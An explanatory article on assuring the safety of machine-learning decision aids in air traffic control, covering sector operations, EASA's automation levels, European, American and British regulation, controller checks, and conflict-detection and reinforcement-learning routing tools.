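# Safety of machine-learning decision aids in air traffic management

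## How air traffic is controlled and where learned tools fit

Air traffic control keeps aircraft a safe distance apart and gets them to their destinations without needless delay. Controllers watch aircraft on radar displays and instruct pilots by radio or, increasingly, by text over a data link. Air traffic management is broader, and also includes designing the airspace and making sure that no more flights reach one place than the controllers there can handle.

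Software has supported air traffic control for decades. Much of it consists of decision aids, which give a person a prediction, warning or recommended action. Older aids follow instructions written by engineers, while learned aids get their behaviour from training on data or in simulation. The harm a bad output from either kind can do depends heavily on whose decision it informs and how much time remains for someone to notice the error.

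### One flight through a sector

Airspace is divided into sectors, each with a boundary on the map and altitude limits. One person, the tactical controller, is normally responsible for a sector at any given time, as a University of Warwick researcher explained in a 2026 Stuff article on British controllers. The tactical controller talks to pilots and keeps their aircraft apart.

An airliner flying from Manchester to Munich at 35,000 feet crosses the airspace of the Maastricht Upper Area Control Centre, which handles traffic above 24,500 feet over Belgium, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and part of Germany. EUROCONTROL, the intergovernmental body that coordinates much of European air traffic, runs the centre. For their task analysis in *Towards Human-Automation Teamwork in Shared En-Route Air Traffic Control*, de Rooij, Tisza and colleagues (2022) observed two controllers there for two hours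 each and drew flow charts of how they find and solve conflicts. The sample is small, though the charts also draw on older and broader studies.

Controllers at Maastricht work in pairs. The tactical controller (Maastricht's term is "executive controller") sits beside a planning controller, who deals with the neighbouring sectors and prepares the traffic before it arrives. In quiet hours one person may do both jobs. By the time the Munich flight approaches, controllers in the two sectors have agreed where it will cross the boundary and at what level. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) lists making and keeping such agreements among the six competencies that instructors grade in trainees at NATS, the British air traffic provider.

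The next step is handover, when the previous controller tells the pilot to change frequency and the pilot calls the new sector. A direction finder circles the transmitting aircraft on the radar display so the tactical controller can find it quickly. Controllers spot and solve most conflicts at this first call. A conflict is a predicted loss of separation. Separation is lost when two aircraft are closer than both the horizontal and vertical minimums, commonly 5 nautical miles and 1,000 feet in en-route airspace. Either distance is enough by itself, so one aircraft may cross directly over another if it is at least 1,000 feet higher.

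To find conflicts, the controller compares flights in pairs, starting with their levels, because a glance at two labels rules out many pairs. The controller then compares directions, and checks speeds only if the pair still looks doubtful. If the Munich flight is due to meet a northbound aircraft at the same level, the controller may wait, since wind or a clearance to some other flight can remove a distant conflict. Otherwise the controller issues a clearance, which is an instruction or authorisation such as a new heading or level. Speed clearances are rare here because aircraft at cruising height have little room to speed up or slow down. When tracks cross at a right angle, the controller usually turns the slower aircraft behind the faster one, and someone must later send the slower aircraft back to its route. The next handover begins once the flight nears the far boundary at its agreed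 level.

Carvell and colleagues describe a fail-safe technique that NATS trainees learn in addition to keeping to the separation minima. The controller tries to make sure that aircraft will stay separated even if no further instruction follows. A decision aid can easily miss this. An instructor would mark down a suggested heading that is safe only if a second clearance arrives four minutes later, but the same heading may get an acceptable score for average separation.

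Two other people affect the flight but never speak to its pilot. The supervisor runs the operations room during a shift, assigns controllers to positions and opens or closes sectors as traffic changes. The flow manager works further ahead, balancing expected traffic against capacity. In a keynote on the Maastricht centre, Santurbano said that flow managers need an accurate forecast of the traffic load to plan when sectors should open and close, and so avoid overloads.

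### Layers of decision

Work on the Munich flight starts months before departure, when the airline fixes its schedule and planners estimate how much traffic each part of the network can handle. Closer to the day, if too many flights are planned through the same airspace, Europe's network manager usually imposes a "regulation", which holds some of them on the ground. Dalmau, Genestier and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Machine Learning Approach to Predict the Evolution of Air Traffic Flow* that the delay can keep changing until the aircraft leaves.

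Hours to minutes ahead, staff decide how to handle the traffic actually coming. The supervisor can split a busy sector in two if there are controllers to staff both halves. The planning controller starts checking particular pairs of aircraft, with help from medium-term conflict detection, software that compares predicted trajectories. FlightGlobal reported that in field trials at Maastricht, Malmö and Rome, the software alerted controllers up to 20 minutes ahead. The planner may then disregard the problem, monitor it, solve it or pass it to the tactical controller, according to AIN's *Eurocontrol upbeat over conflict resolution tool* (2007).

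If these steps don't resolve the conflict, Maastricht has two remaining ground-based alerts. The near-term alert appears when software predicts a loss of separation within six minutes, and the short-term alert appears when the predicted loss is two minutes away. Two airliners flying head-on at 450 knots each close at 15 nautical miles a minute, so the short-term alert would appear when they were about 35 miles apart, and they would cover the last five miles in 20 seconds.

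The final defence against a collision is the traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS) on board the aircraft. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) explains that TCAS shows pilots nearby traffic, warns them if a collision looks imminent and, if necessary, tells them to climb or descend.

| Layer | Time left | Who acts | Errors it can still catch |
|---|---|---|---|
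| Schedules and flows | Months to hours | Network and flow managers | More flights than a sector can take |
| Sector plans | Hours to minutes | Flow manager, supervisor, planning controller | A traffic forecast that was too low; two flights due at the same place and level |
| Clearances | Minutes | Tactical controller | A conflict that planning missed; a pilot who misheard or strayed |
| Ground conflict alerts | About 6 to 2 minutes | Tactical controller, after an alert | A conflict that the controller overlooked or created |
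| Airborne collision avoidance | Under a minute | Pilots, after an alert on board | An imminent collision, whatever its cause, if the other aircraft has a working transponder |

These layers share some of their inputs, so one wrong input can make two of them fail at once. The near-term alert at Maastricht projects each flight along its cleared route, so a clearance that the controller entered wrongly could make the projection wrong. The short-term alert avoids this problem by using only radar, but as a result it gives some premature alerts. A fast-climbing aircraft may trigger one even though it is about to level out safely below the other aircraft. Controllers get used to this. One told the Warwick researcher that the predictions are right "98% of the time, or whatever they are", and that one learns the situations in which they are not. The figure is a recollection, not a measurement, but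 the remark shows how people learn from experience how far to trust an alert.

People also link the layers. Suppose a forecast undercounts the traffic, so the supervisor leaves two sectors combined that should have been split. No pair of aircraft is in danger yet, but the controller who must catch every later conflict is now overloaded. De Rooij and colleagues note that busy controllers are more prone to take the first satisfactory solution they see. There are more defences against an error made hours ahead than against a bad clearance, but the early error can weaken several of them.

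### Prediction, warning, recommendation, automatic action

A prediction tool estimates what will probably happen and leaves its user to decide what to do. The Maastricht Upper Area Control Centre (MUAC) has used a learned one since 2018. Flight plans are poor guides to the path an aircraft will fly, partly because military areas open and close, and controllers then send flights straight through or around them. *Deep-Learning Based Reduction of Uncertainty in MUAC's Operational System* (Belkoura, 2021) describes a neural network that uses the flight plan and the military schedule to predict the flown route up to six hours before the aircraft arrives. The predicted route feeds into the flow manager's count of expected aircraft in each sector. In 2021 these predictions covered 10 to 15 percent of traffic.

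Belkoura also reports that a more accurate predicted trajectory did not always give a more accurate sequence of sectors. A predicted path can be closer to the true one and still fall on the wrong side of a boundary, so that the flight counts towards the wrong sector. A second model predicts whether a flight will skip a sector on its route because of controllers' working habits. If it predicts a skip that does not happen, the sector's count is too low, which Belkoura treats as the more serious error.

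A warning calls attention to something that needs a response. The short-term conflict alert is the standard example.

A recommendation names an action. Controllers at Maastricht already handle simple recommendations in the form of requests to slow aircraft so that they do not have to circle near a busy airport. EUROCONTROL counted 27,000 such requests in 2025, for flights into Heathrow, Gatwick, Amsterdam and Paris. Scheduling arrivals in this way does not require a learned model.

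An automatic tool acts without anyone approving the action at the time. The German Aerospace Center (DLR) has built a "digital air traffic controller" that takes over some tasks from a human controller, so far only in simulation. DLR's *AI opens up new possibilities for air traffic control and the cockpit* (2026) reports that the two together managed up to 25 percent more traffic than the current maximum for a sector. This result measures capacity and does not show how well the human would step in when the digital controller goes wrong.

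A system that recommends actions can differ only slightly from one that takes them. De Rooij and colleagues separate "managed-by-consent", in which the system carries out a proposal only after the controller accepts it, from "managed-by-exception", in which it goes ahead unless the controller rejects the proposal in time. The screen might look nearly the same in both cases, but under the second arrangement a distracted controller can approve a proposal simply by not responding. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator, sorts machine-learning applications into levels, beginning with those that enhance human capabilities.

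### Four techniques under one name

CANSO, the trade association of air navigation providers, describes AI as a generic term covering many disciplines in its *Emerging Technologies for Future Skies Whitepaper Artificial Intelligence* (2021). In air traffic management, the term can refer to any of four techniques, and evidence that one is safe does not apply to the others.

In supervised learning, a model trains on past cases with known answers until it can estimate the answer for a new case. Maastricht's route predictor is trained this way, using the track each aircraft flew as the answer. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions in a simulator, receives a score for the results and gradually shifts towards actions that score well. Its designers choose what the score measures, and training does not teach the program to take account of anything they leave out.

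Optimisation involves no training. For each new traffic situation, the software searches through possible plans for the one that scores best on a chosen measure, such as least delay. Zou, Lyu and Borst (2026), in *Solution space path planning*, built a search of this kind that found conflict-free routes through a Dutch sector in 3.2 milliseconds on average. Hand-written rules are the oldest approach. Experts state what to do in each type of situation, and the program follows their instructions.

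Kent, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control*, describe the usual trade-off. Optimisation-based methods perform strongly but are difficult to verify and explain, while rule-based systems are transparent but rarely check whether a plan stays safe if the wind shifts or a pilot responds late. The paper counts reinforcement learning among the optimisation-based methods. That grouping suits its purpose, but an assessor can read an optimiser's objective and constraints, whereas a reinforcement-learning policy is encoded in numerical parameters set by training. CANSO's magazine *Airspace*, in *Assessing the potential of artificial intelligence*, describes the consequence as a move from certifying code to certifying datasets and training programmes.

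Real products mix techniques. Belkoura's network, for example, is added to the centre's existing hard-coded logic, so even a single forecast can be partly learned and partly hard-coded.

### What is in use and what is still research

In January 2026 Carvell and colleagues wrote that no system in operation automates the controller's decisions, and this still appears to be true in December 2026. They added that existing tools identify conflicts and predict flight paths "without offering suggestions of what actions to take". That was already a little too strong, because in March 2024 Maastricht introduced the Lateral Obstacle and Resolution Display (LORD), which gives controllers much more than a conflict alert. According to TU Delft (2024), it shows them the complete space of safe and unsafe actions, though it does not pick one. LORD came from research on geometric displays of the constraints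 on an aircraft's heading and speed, so it is not evidence for learned advice.

Maastricht wants to go further with ARGOS. EUROCONTROL's *ARGOS Factsheet* describes software that would propose the best conflict-free solutions and, under certain conditions such as night traffic, carry them out itself. Carvell and colleagues call it the closest anyone has come to automating decisions, but note that it was not yet in operation and finds solutions using heuristics (rules of thumb). Agents from Project Bluebird, the British research programme behind their paper, control traffic only in simulation. In July 2026, Zou and colleagues judged that machine-learning methods still had "a long way to go" before operational control, largely because of trust and certification.

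The newest tool is SMART, from the US Federal Aviation Administration. Hurt (2026) reported in *Atlanta one of first to see new AI air traffic control tool* that SMART helps identify more efficient routes and had reached Atlanta by November. WFTV's *New AI system launched to assist air traffic controllers with flight routes* (2026) reported that controllers still make the final decision.

Learned tools have progressed furthest in tasks that don't involve separating individual aircraft. The forecasts at Maastricht are one example, and the German provider DFS also uses Maastricht's flow-management tool at Karlsruhe. EUROCONTROL supplies airports with models for spacing aircraft on approach, trained on each airport's own weather and flight records. At a EUROCONTROL event in November 2026, companies and providers showed tools for predicting delays, balancing demand against capacity and reconfiguring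 airspace. *Key takeaways from FLY AI 2026 event at Innovation Hub of Eurocontrol* (Corry, 2026) lists these tools alongside digital assistants for controllers. The programme included both deployments and validation results, so being listed does not establish that a tool is in daily use.

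## Setting the tool's task, authority and legal requirements

A tool's provider has to write down what the tool is for before anyone tests it. That statement opens the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a change to the service is safe enough. "Supports controllers in resolving conflicts" is too vague, because it could describe a coloured line on a radar display or a program that sends instructions to aircraft, and no single set of tests could cover both.

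### Writing the first document

In Issue 02 of its Concept Paper on machine learning (March 2024), EASA asks the applicant to write a concept of operations that names the users, their roles and expected training, and the tasks each will carry out with the system. The applicant also describes how the work is divided between person and software, and defines the operational domain, meaning the conditions in which the system is designed to work. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests that regulators also ask what the system should not be used for and who remains responsible.

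A first draft for an invented tool, a heading adviser at an en-route centre, might read:

> The adviser suggests one heading to resolve a predicted conflict between two aircraft, for use by a licensed tactical controller who has completed the training course. The suggestion influences which aircraft the controller turns and how far, but the controller decides whether to turn either one and speaks every clearance to the pilot. The adviser may run when both aircraft are in level cruise above 24,500 feet, the predicted loss of separation is 6 to 15 minutes away, radar and flight-plan data are arriving normally, and two controllers staff the sector. While it runs, the sector may hold up to 16 aircraft, or 10 when pilots are turning to avoid storms. Controllers must not use the adviser after a near-term conflict alert, or treat the absence of a suggestion as evidence that no conflict exists. Supervisors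 must not open fewer sectors because the adviser is running. The controller is responsible for each clearance. The air traffic provider is responsible for keeping the adviser within these limits and for leaving controllers enough time to check its suggestions. The supplier is responsible for the model's performance within the limits.

The numbers are made up, and a real provider would have to justify each one. The sentence about whether to turn an aircraft at all is important because controllers often wait before acting on a distant conflict, and a tool that always offers a heading could push them to act sooner. Testers will look for that effect only if the document includes waiting among the controller's options.

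The two traffic limits follow EASA's advice that the permitted range of one condition may depend on another. If a model's training data includes many busy days and many stormy days but hardly any that were both, separate limits on traffic and weather would still allow its use on busy, stormy days.

EASA distinguishes the operational domain, which describes the whole system, from the operational design domain, a more detailed version for the learned component. "Level cruise" in the draft would become ranges of speed, crossing angle and wind, which developers use to choose training data and later to monitor live data. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, points out that EASA gives only limited guidance on deriving the second from the first. This is difficult in practice because radar data has no field for "pilots are turning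 to avoid storms", so the limit goes unenforced unless the software infers the condition or someone sets it manually.

The ban on opening fewer sectors protects the rest of the argument. If managers respond to a useful tool by giving each controller more traffic, they use up the time meant for checking its suggestions. Controllers are likely to notice such problems early, and EASA wants user representatives involved from planning through to approval. It also wants the document's scenarios to include degraded modes, so the draft still needs to describe what the controller does when suggestions arrive late or stop.

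Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij (2026) hold in *Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation* that a system's decisions must be traceable to an accountable person or organisation. Naming the controller formally meets this requirement, but it is hardly fair if the controller had four seconds to look at the decision. The draft therefore makes the provider answerable for how much time the controller has.

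### EASA's levels, from 1A to 3B

EASA classifies a machine-learning system by how much it decides and does, and by how much authority its user keeps. It defines authority as the ability to make decisions without the other party's approval. The examples in this table are illustrative and do not come from EASA.

| Level | What the system does | User's authority | Possible air traffic example |
|---|---|---|---|
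| 1A, human augmentation | Gathers or analyses information | Full | A forecast of sector workload |
| 1B, human assistance | Supports a choice between actions | Full | A suggested heading that the controller speaks to the pilot |
| 2A, human-AI cooperation | Acts automatically under the user's direction | Full | A heading that the software transmits once the controller accepts it |
| 2B, human-AI collaboration | Makes and carries out some decisions while the user monitors | Partial | Software that issues routine clearances while a controller watches |
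| 3A, safeguarded automation | Decides and acts, with a user who can step in when alerted | Limited | A quiet night sector that calls a controller only if something goes wrong |
| 3B, non-supervised automation | Decides and acts with no user involved | None | A sector without a controller |

EASA assigns one level to the whole system, based on its highest capability, and that level applies in every operating mode. For example, a learned tool that only suggests headings by day but issues them itself at night would have the night-time level at all times. An applicant who is unsure between two levels should assume the higher one.

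Only systems that contain machine learning get a level, so Maastricht's geometric LORD display doesn't need one, though the centre still has to show that it is safe. EASA treats criticality, or how much harm an error could do, separately from the level, and uses both to decide how much evidence to ask for. An error in a Level 1A forecast that leaves two busy sectors combined could do more harm than an error in a Level 2A tool that handles routine frequency changes.

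A workload forecast for a supervisor is Level 1A. EASA explicitly places prediction at this level, as a way of adding to the information a person sees. If the same screen also proposes splitting the sector at 14:20, it supports a choice between actions and becomes Level 1B. EASA's 2026 paper also describes a Level 0, for systems with no direct user interaction and no link to decision-making. Maastricht's learned route predictor runs in the background, but Level 0 would be a poor fit because its output changes the traffic count that flow managers act on.

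A tool that suggests a heading is at EASA's Level 1B if the controller must accept the heading before it is used and also delivers it to the pilot. A single suggestion counts as decision support because the controller can still accept or change it. EASA gives the comparable example of a pilot who validates or amends a suggested radio frequency.

A system that issues clearances under supervision is harder to classify, because people use "supervision" loosely. EASA uses it for a system that takes some decisions in relative independence while the user monitors it and can intervene in every action. This is Level 2B, which also requires the system and the user to share a picture of the situation and reallocate tasks during operation. If the controller can cross-check every decision and the division of tasks is fixed in advance, the system is Level 2A. If the controller is not monitoring the system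 and steps in only after an alarm, it is Level 3A, regardless of how it is marketed. Stroeve and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that no AI-based system with a medium level of automation was active in aviation operations, so nobody has yet tried EASA's Level 2 guidance on a working system.

### How an interface can change the level

Three versions of the heading adviser could use the same trained model and differ only in their interface. In the original, the controller reads "turn left heading 240" and says it to the pilot. The second adds an "accept" button that sends the heading by data link. The third sends the heading after ten seconds unless the controller rejects it.

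The original adviser is Level 1B. Adding the button moves it to 2A, because EASA includes at that level systems that carry out an action automatically even when the user has taken the decision. EASA defines 1B as leaving the action solely to the user, but in a note in the same passage it allows some automatic action at Level 1 and calls it irrelevant to the classification. EASA's instruction to assume the higher level when in doubt resolves this inconsistency in favour of 2A.

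The countdown makes the adviser "managed-by-exception", which gives the software authority in EASA's sense. The safer classification is therefore 2B. A provider might argue for 2A on the grounds that the controller can override each decision, but that argument depends on the controller having time to examine every suggestion before the countdown ends, which is least likely in heavy traffic.

These changes also remove chances to catch an error. A controller who speaks a heading has to read it first, and may notice an error while saying it. With a button, the controller can send the heading in one click without reading it. Overriding it after that means issuing a second clearance to an aircraft that may already be turning, rather than just cancelling a suggestion. A supplier might ship the button as a minor display update, but the provider should reopen the first document before accepting the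 update.

### The European legal route

The main European law for introducing such a tool, Regulation (EU) 2017/373, predates the AI Act and contains nothing specific to AI. It requires an air traffic provider to assess any change to its "functional system", which covers people and procedures as well as equipment. The provider must therefore assess the heading adviser together with the training, staffing and fallback that go with it. This approach suits learned tools well. Stroeve and colleagues argue that an AI-based system's effect depends on the people, procedures and other systems around it, so safety is not an intrinsic property of the system.

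The type of assessment depends on who makes the change. A provider of air traffic services, which include air traffic control, carries out a safety assessment. Under official guidance on the regulation, it should allow for uncertainty when comparing the estimated risk with its safety criteria. Other providers, such as a company that supplies surveillance data, carry out a "safety support assessment" instead. They must show that their service will behave as specified, and only as specified, in a stated context. The control centre that uses the service must still work out how an error would affect traffic. Two further regulations from 2023 cover the equipment (2023/1768) and the organisations that design or produce it (2023/1769).

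The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, adds requirements for "high-risk" systems on matters such as data governance, record-keeping and human oversight, but these do not bind air traffic tools directly. Under the amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), only a few of the Act's articles, including Article 108, apply to high-risk systems in products covered by certain sector laws. Article 108 amends Regulation (EU) 2018/1139, the EU's basic law on aviation safety, to require the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes detailed aviation rules about AI safety components, including rules for air traffic management. The requirements will therefore affect providers only through those rules.

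In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act to extend the Commission's duty to seven more articles of the aviation law. The commentary in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* describes this as a technical correction that does not change aviation's existing approval and enforcement arrangements. The Omnibus also postponed many of the Act's high-risk requirements. Those for products under sector laws now start in August 2028, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). But Article 108 was not delayed, and *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, the amended Article 113 of the Act, gives its starting date as 27 July 2026. A provider must already assess changes under the 2017 regulation, and future aviation rules on AI will have their own dates, so August 2028 is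 not the provider's deadline.

EASA is drafting those rules in two stages. NPA 2025-07, a "notice of proposed amendment" from November 2025, sets out general specifications for trustworthy AI across aviation. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as saying a second proposal will link these specifications to existing aviation regulations. EASA's terms of reference for the work, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, list the regulations EASA intends to amend, including those on air traffic services, ground equipment and controller licensing. Until those regulations are amended, the general specifications are not linked to the rules under which an air traffic provider gets a change approved.

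AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2026) reported that the second proposal would come in 2026. EASA's September conference paper lists the first proposal among the agency's recent AI work, but not a second. A delay would not be surprising, since a schedule Waller presented for the agency in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* runs this phase of work to 2027.

Issue 02 of EASA's guidance covers only supervised and unsupervised learning, in models that stay frozen after approval. Applicants can use its method to describe and classify a heading adviser trained by reinforcement learning, but not its detailed guidance on learning assurance. Proposed Issue 03, which EASA (2026) released for comment in June, adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 systems. According to mefby.vercel.app's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned summary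 of the opening chapters, Issue 03 would also allow a one-step reduction in the required assurance level for a system that demonstrably makes operations safer. An applicant with a good conflict-detection tool might want to use this reduction, but should not plan a safety case around it while Issue 03 is a draft.

| Document | Status in late 2026 | Effect on an air traffic provider |
|---|---|---|
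| Regulation (EU) 2017/373 | Binding | Must assess each change to its functional system |
| Regulations (EU) 2023/1768 and 2023/1769 | Binding | Needs equipment, and suppliers, that meet the approval rules |
| AI Act, Article 108, as extended in July 2026 | Binding on the Commission | None until new aviation rules follow |
| NPA 2025-07 | Proposal | Shows what EASA is likely to require |
| Second proposal | Promised for 2026; not on EASA's September list | Would connect the AI specifications to air traffic rules |
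| Concept Paper Issue 02 | Guidance | Offers a method for preparing evidence |
| Concept Paper Proposed Issue 03 | Draft; comments closed on 12 August 2026 | Gives early notice of guidance on more techniques |

### The American and British approaches

The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) is a strategy, not a regulation. It distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed once in use, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. Under the roadmap, the demands on a system increase with its risk, whereas EASA considers both risk and the system's level of authority.

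The FAA's roadmap differs most clearly from EASA's thinking in advising against personifying AI. The FAA wants people to treat AI as a tool, so that responsibility stays with humans. EASA writes of "human-AI teaming" and shared situation awareness, although it concedes in a note that software has no awareness, only a representation of the situation. The FAA's wording has an advantage for a safety case because it makes it harder to assign a task to "the team" when one member cannot be held responsible. The FAA also both regulates aviation and runs US air traffic control, so with a tool like SMART the same agency both seeks and grants approval.

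In *Building Trust in AI* (2024), the UK Civil Aviation Authority starts from five principles adapted from the British government's general policy on AI: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress. The AI Act does not apply to air traffic services in Britain, but Britain kept its own version of Regulation 2017/373 when it left the EU. A British provider therefore has much the same duty to assess a change as a European one, but without EASA's levels. A regulator in any of the three systems could use the one-page description of the heading adviser, but "Level 1B" would be meaningful only to EASA.

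### When a controller's check counts as verification

A supplier may argue that a model needs less evidence of its own if a controller checks every suggestion. EASA's 2026 paper offers some support for this view. It proposes that an AI tool used by an approved organisation may not need qualification, meaning formal evidence that it is fit for its purpose, if its outputs are "fully and independently verified". If people rely on an output in safety-related work without such verification, the tool would need qualification in proportion to the risk.

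This is a policy position in a conference paper, and it would not excuse a provider from assessing the change under the 2017 regulation. It is unclear whether EASA had live control in mind. The rule is easy to apply to office work. For example, an analyst who receives a proposed sector plan on Monday can run it through a separate simulator before anyone uses it on Friday.

A controller would find it hard to check every suggestion fully. Suppose the tool suggests a heading for one of 16 aircraft in a sector. A full check compares the new path with those of the other 15 and considers whether the aircraft will stay safe if no second clearance follows. The controller may be able to rule out ten aircraft at a glance because they are at different levels. If each of the remaining five takes three seconds, the check takes 15 seconds, during which pilots keep calling. At four suggestions a minute,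 checking would take up the whole minute, and the controller would have to skip some checks or fall behind.

A controller's check of the tool's advice can fail to be independent even in quiet traffic. A wrongly entered clearance could cause errors in both the advice and the display, so comparing them would not reveal the mistake. A controller who sees the suggested heading before thinking about the conflict may also be influenced by it. Software could do part of this check better. A separate conflict checker, with its own trajectory calculation based on radar, could test every suggested heading against all nearby traffic in a fraction of a second. It would verify separation under its own assumptions about wind and pilot response, but it wouldn't assess whether the turn was necessary or would create work for the next sector.

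A supervisor has to staff a sector before the traffic arrives, so they cannot check a workload forecast before acting on it. A second forecast may disagree with the first, but it cannot show that either is right. Omissions are worse still, because when the tool misses a conflict, the controller has no output to check.

The original heading adviser might pass in light traffic, if controllers work out their own solution before looking at the suggestion and have time to compare the two. This case is narrow, and working this way uses up most of the time the tool was meant to save. EASA warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. A provider who wants to rely on the controller's check should therefore treat it as a safety function, with a stated time allowance and a traffic limit, and test whether controllers can perform it.

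## Tools that advise on tactical routing

Before software can suggest a heading, it has to estimate where each aircraft is going, find the pairs that will come too close, and look for a change that separates them without causing trouble elsewhere. A network trained by reinforcement learning may do all of this in one pass. Other designs keep the steps separate, which makes it easier to tell which step caused a bad suggestion.

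### From radar track to suggested heading

The Advanced Autoplanner is a research system built by IBM and LFV, Sweden's main air traffic provider. It is a useful example because its steps are separate. *Towards AI-based Air Traffic Control* (Srivatsa, Ganti and colleagues, 2021) describes how it works and where it went wrong. The system has no learned parts, though its designers hoped to add some later to rank the options.

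The software takes one aircraft's position, height, speed, heading and rate of climb from a radar update. It combines these with the flight plan to project the path ahead as a series of segments, with a new segment wherever the aircraft turns at a waypoint or levels off.

Next, the software looks for conflicts. Calculating the exact timing for every pair of aircraft would be slow, so it first discards pairs whose paths never come within five miles of each other horizontally, then pairs whose altitudes never come within 1,000 feet. It calculates timing only for the remaining pairs. These shortcuts can't discard a real conflict as long as the aircraft fly as predicted, but that assumption turned out to be the weak point.

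For each conflict, the software tries changes of speed, heading and level in steps of Mach 0.01, 5 degrees and 1,000 feet, starting with the smallest. It recalculates the path for each candidate and checks it against the other traffic, because a turn that avoids one aircraft may create a conflict with another, called a secondary conflict. The software can identify the secondary conflict that ruled out a candidate, so it could show a controller why it did not suggest a left turn, for example. If no candidate is safe, it picks the one that keeps the aircraft furthest apart. A control-room version would have to mark that advice clearly, because it would otherwise look the same on the screen as safe advice.

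The software then ranks the safe candidates, placing smaller changes higher. It can also rank a change of speed above a change of level. In the trials, it sent the top candidate straight to the simulator. When a controller uses the tool, the software displays the advice instead, and the delay before the pilot receives it matters. An aircraft at 480 knots covers two nautical miles in 15 seconds, so a heading that was right when it appeared may be wrong by the time the controller has read it to the pilot. The tool has to keep rechecking the displayed advice and remove it once it no longer works.

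LFV and IBM ran 20 simulations of about two and a half hours each. Ten had normal traffic, peaking at 17 to 21 aircraft in the sector at once, and ten had heavier traffic, peaking at 25 to 29. Aircraft lost separation eight times, six of them in the heavier traffic. Seven of the losses involved the software's assumption that every aircraft climbs at 1,000 feet a minute, as some aircraft did not clear the other traffic as early as predicted. A backlog of radar updates contributed to one of these losses and caused the eighth, in which the software issued no instruction. A better search for manoeuvres would not have helped much, because the search used a wrong prediction or started too late.

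### The closest-approach calculation

The usual way to test a pair of aircraft for conflict is a short calculation. Let r be B's position relative to A, and v be B's velocity relative to A. If both aircraft fly straight at constant speed, they are closest at time t*, when they are a distance d apart:

t* = −(r·v)/|v|²

d = |r + v t*|

The dot product r·v is negative while the aircraft are getting closer. If t* is negative, they have already passed their closest point, and the current distance is the smallest there will be. Aircraft turn at waypoints, so Zou and colleagues apply the formula separately to each pair of straight segments that the two aircraft fly at the same time.

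Suppose A is 40 nautical miles west of a crossing point and flying east, while B is 47 miles south of it and flying north. Both are at the same level and flying at 480 knots, or 8 miles a minute. In coordinates, A is at (−40, 0) and B is at (0, −47), so r = (40, −47) and v = (−8, 8). Then r·v = −696 and |v|² = 128, which gives t* = 696/128 = 5.44 minutes. At that time B's position relative to A is (−3.5, −3.5), so d = 4.95 miles, which is a conflict if the minimum separation is five miles.

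This is barely a conflict. The aircraft would be too close for 7.5 seconds, and their separation would fall about 300 feet short of the minimum. If B flies 2% slower, at about 470 knots, A still crosses first, but the distance grows to 5.57 miles and there is no conflict. If B flies 2% faster, the distance falls to 4.34 miles. A modest error in the wind forecast could account for either change.

If both speeds may be off by 2%, the true distance for the original pair could be anywhere from 3.7 to 6.2 miles. A tool that flags only predicted distances below five miles would miss some real conflicts, and might drop and restore this one as radar updates came in. The usual remedy is to add a margin to the five miles. For this crossing, flagging every pair predicted to pass within about 6.3 miles would allow for the 2% error, but it would also mean turning some aircraft that would have passed safely.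 The effect of a speed error grows with time, so a conflict 11 minutes away would need roughly twice the margin. A single fixed margin will therefore be too small for distant conflicts or too large for near ones.

Margins also have to allow for pilots who don't follow instructions exactly. In one Autoplanner run, the software was aiming for a separation of 6.1 miles rather than five when it instructed a simulated pilot to turn 5 degrees. The pilot turned only 2 degrees, and the predicted separation rose from 2.9 miles to 4.4. The software needed two more instructions to reach its target.

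An alternative is to simulate the same situation many times with different winds, climb rates and pilot delays, and count how often the aircraft come too close. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) describes BluebirdDT, a simulator that supports this. It draws aircraft performance from a model fitted to past flights. It can delay a pilot's response, and it gives the software under test a wind forecast while hiding the true wind. Repeated simulation is more realistic than a fixed margin, but it covers only the errors that someone has put into the simulator.

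### What an assessor can inspect

Tools that share the same conflict test can still choose manoeuvres in very different ways.

| Method | How it chooses a manoeuvre | What an assessor can inspect | Typical failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | A trained network turns the current situation into an action | The inputs, allowed actions, reward and test results, but little of the network's reasoning | Gaps in the reward; streams of tiny corrections; unfamiliar traffic |
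| Optimisation | A search looks for the plan with the best score | The objective, the constraints and the score of any plan | Plans that only just meet a limit; paths that look odd to controllers; slow searches |
| Rules | The software matches each conflict to a standard remedy | Every rule, and the rule behind each action | Cases that no rule covers; secondary conflicts |
| Solution-space planning | The software maps the blocked moves and searches the rest | The blocked areas and each step of the search | Boundaries that are wrong because the prediction was; missed routes |

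### Reinforcement learning

The designers of a reinforcement-learning tool choose how it is scored (the reward), what information it receives (the state) and what it may do (the actions). *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes all three for an agent that steers two aircraft through an artificial sector.

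The state consists of ten numbers. Each aircraft has four, which give the turn needed to reach each of the next two route points, the distance from the middle of the route, and the time since the last instruction. The other two give the distance and direction from one aircraft to the other. The agent can turn either aircraft 10 degrees left or right, or do nothing. At each six-second step it loses points for straying from the route, for issuing instructions close together, and for being on course to pass too near the other aircraft, and it can earn a bonus at the end. Training took about 32 million steps, or around 60 hours on a server.

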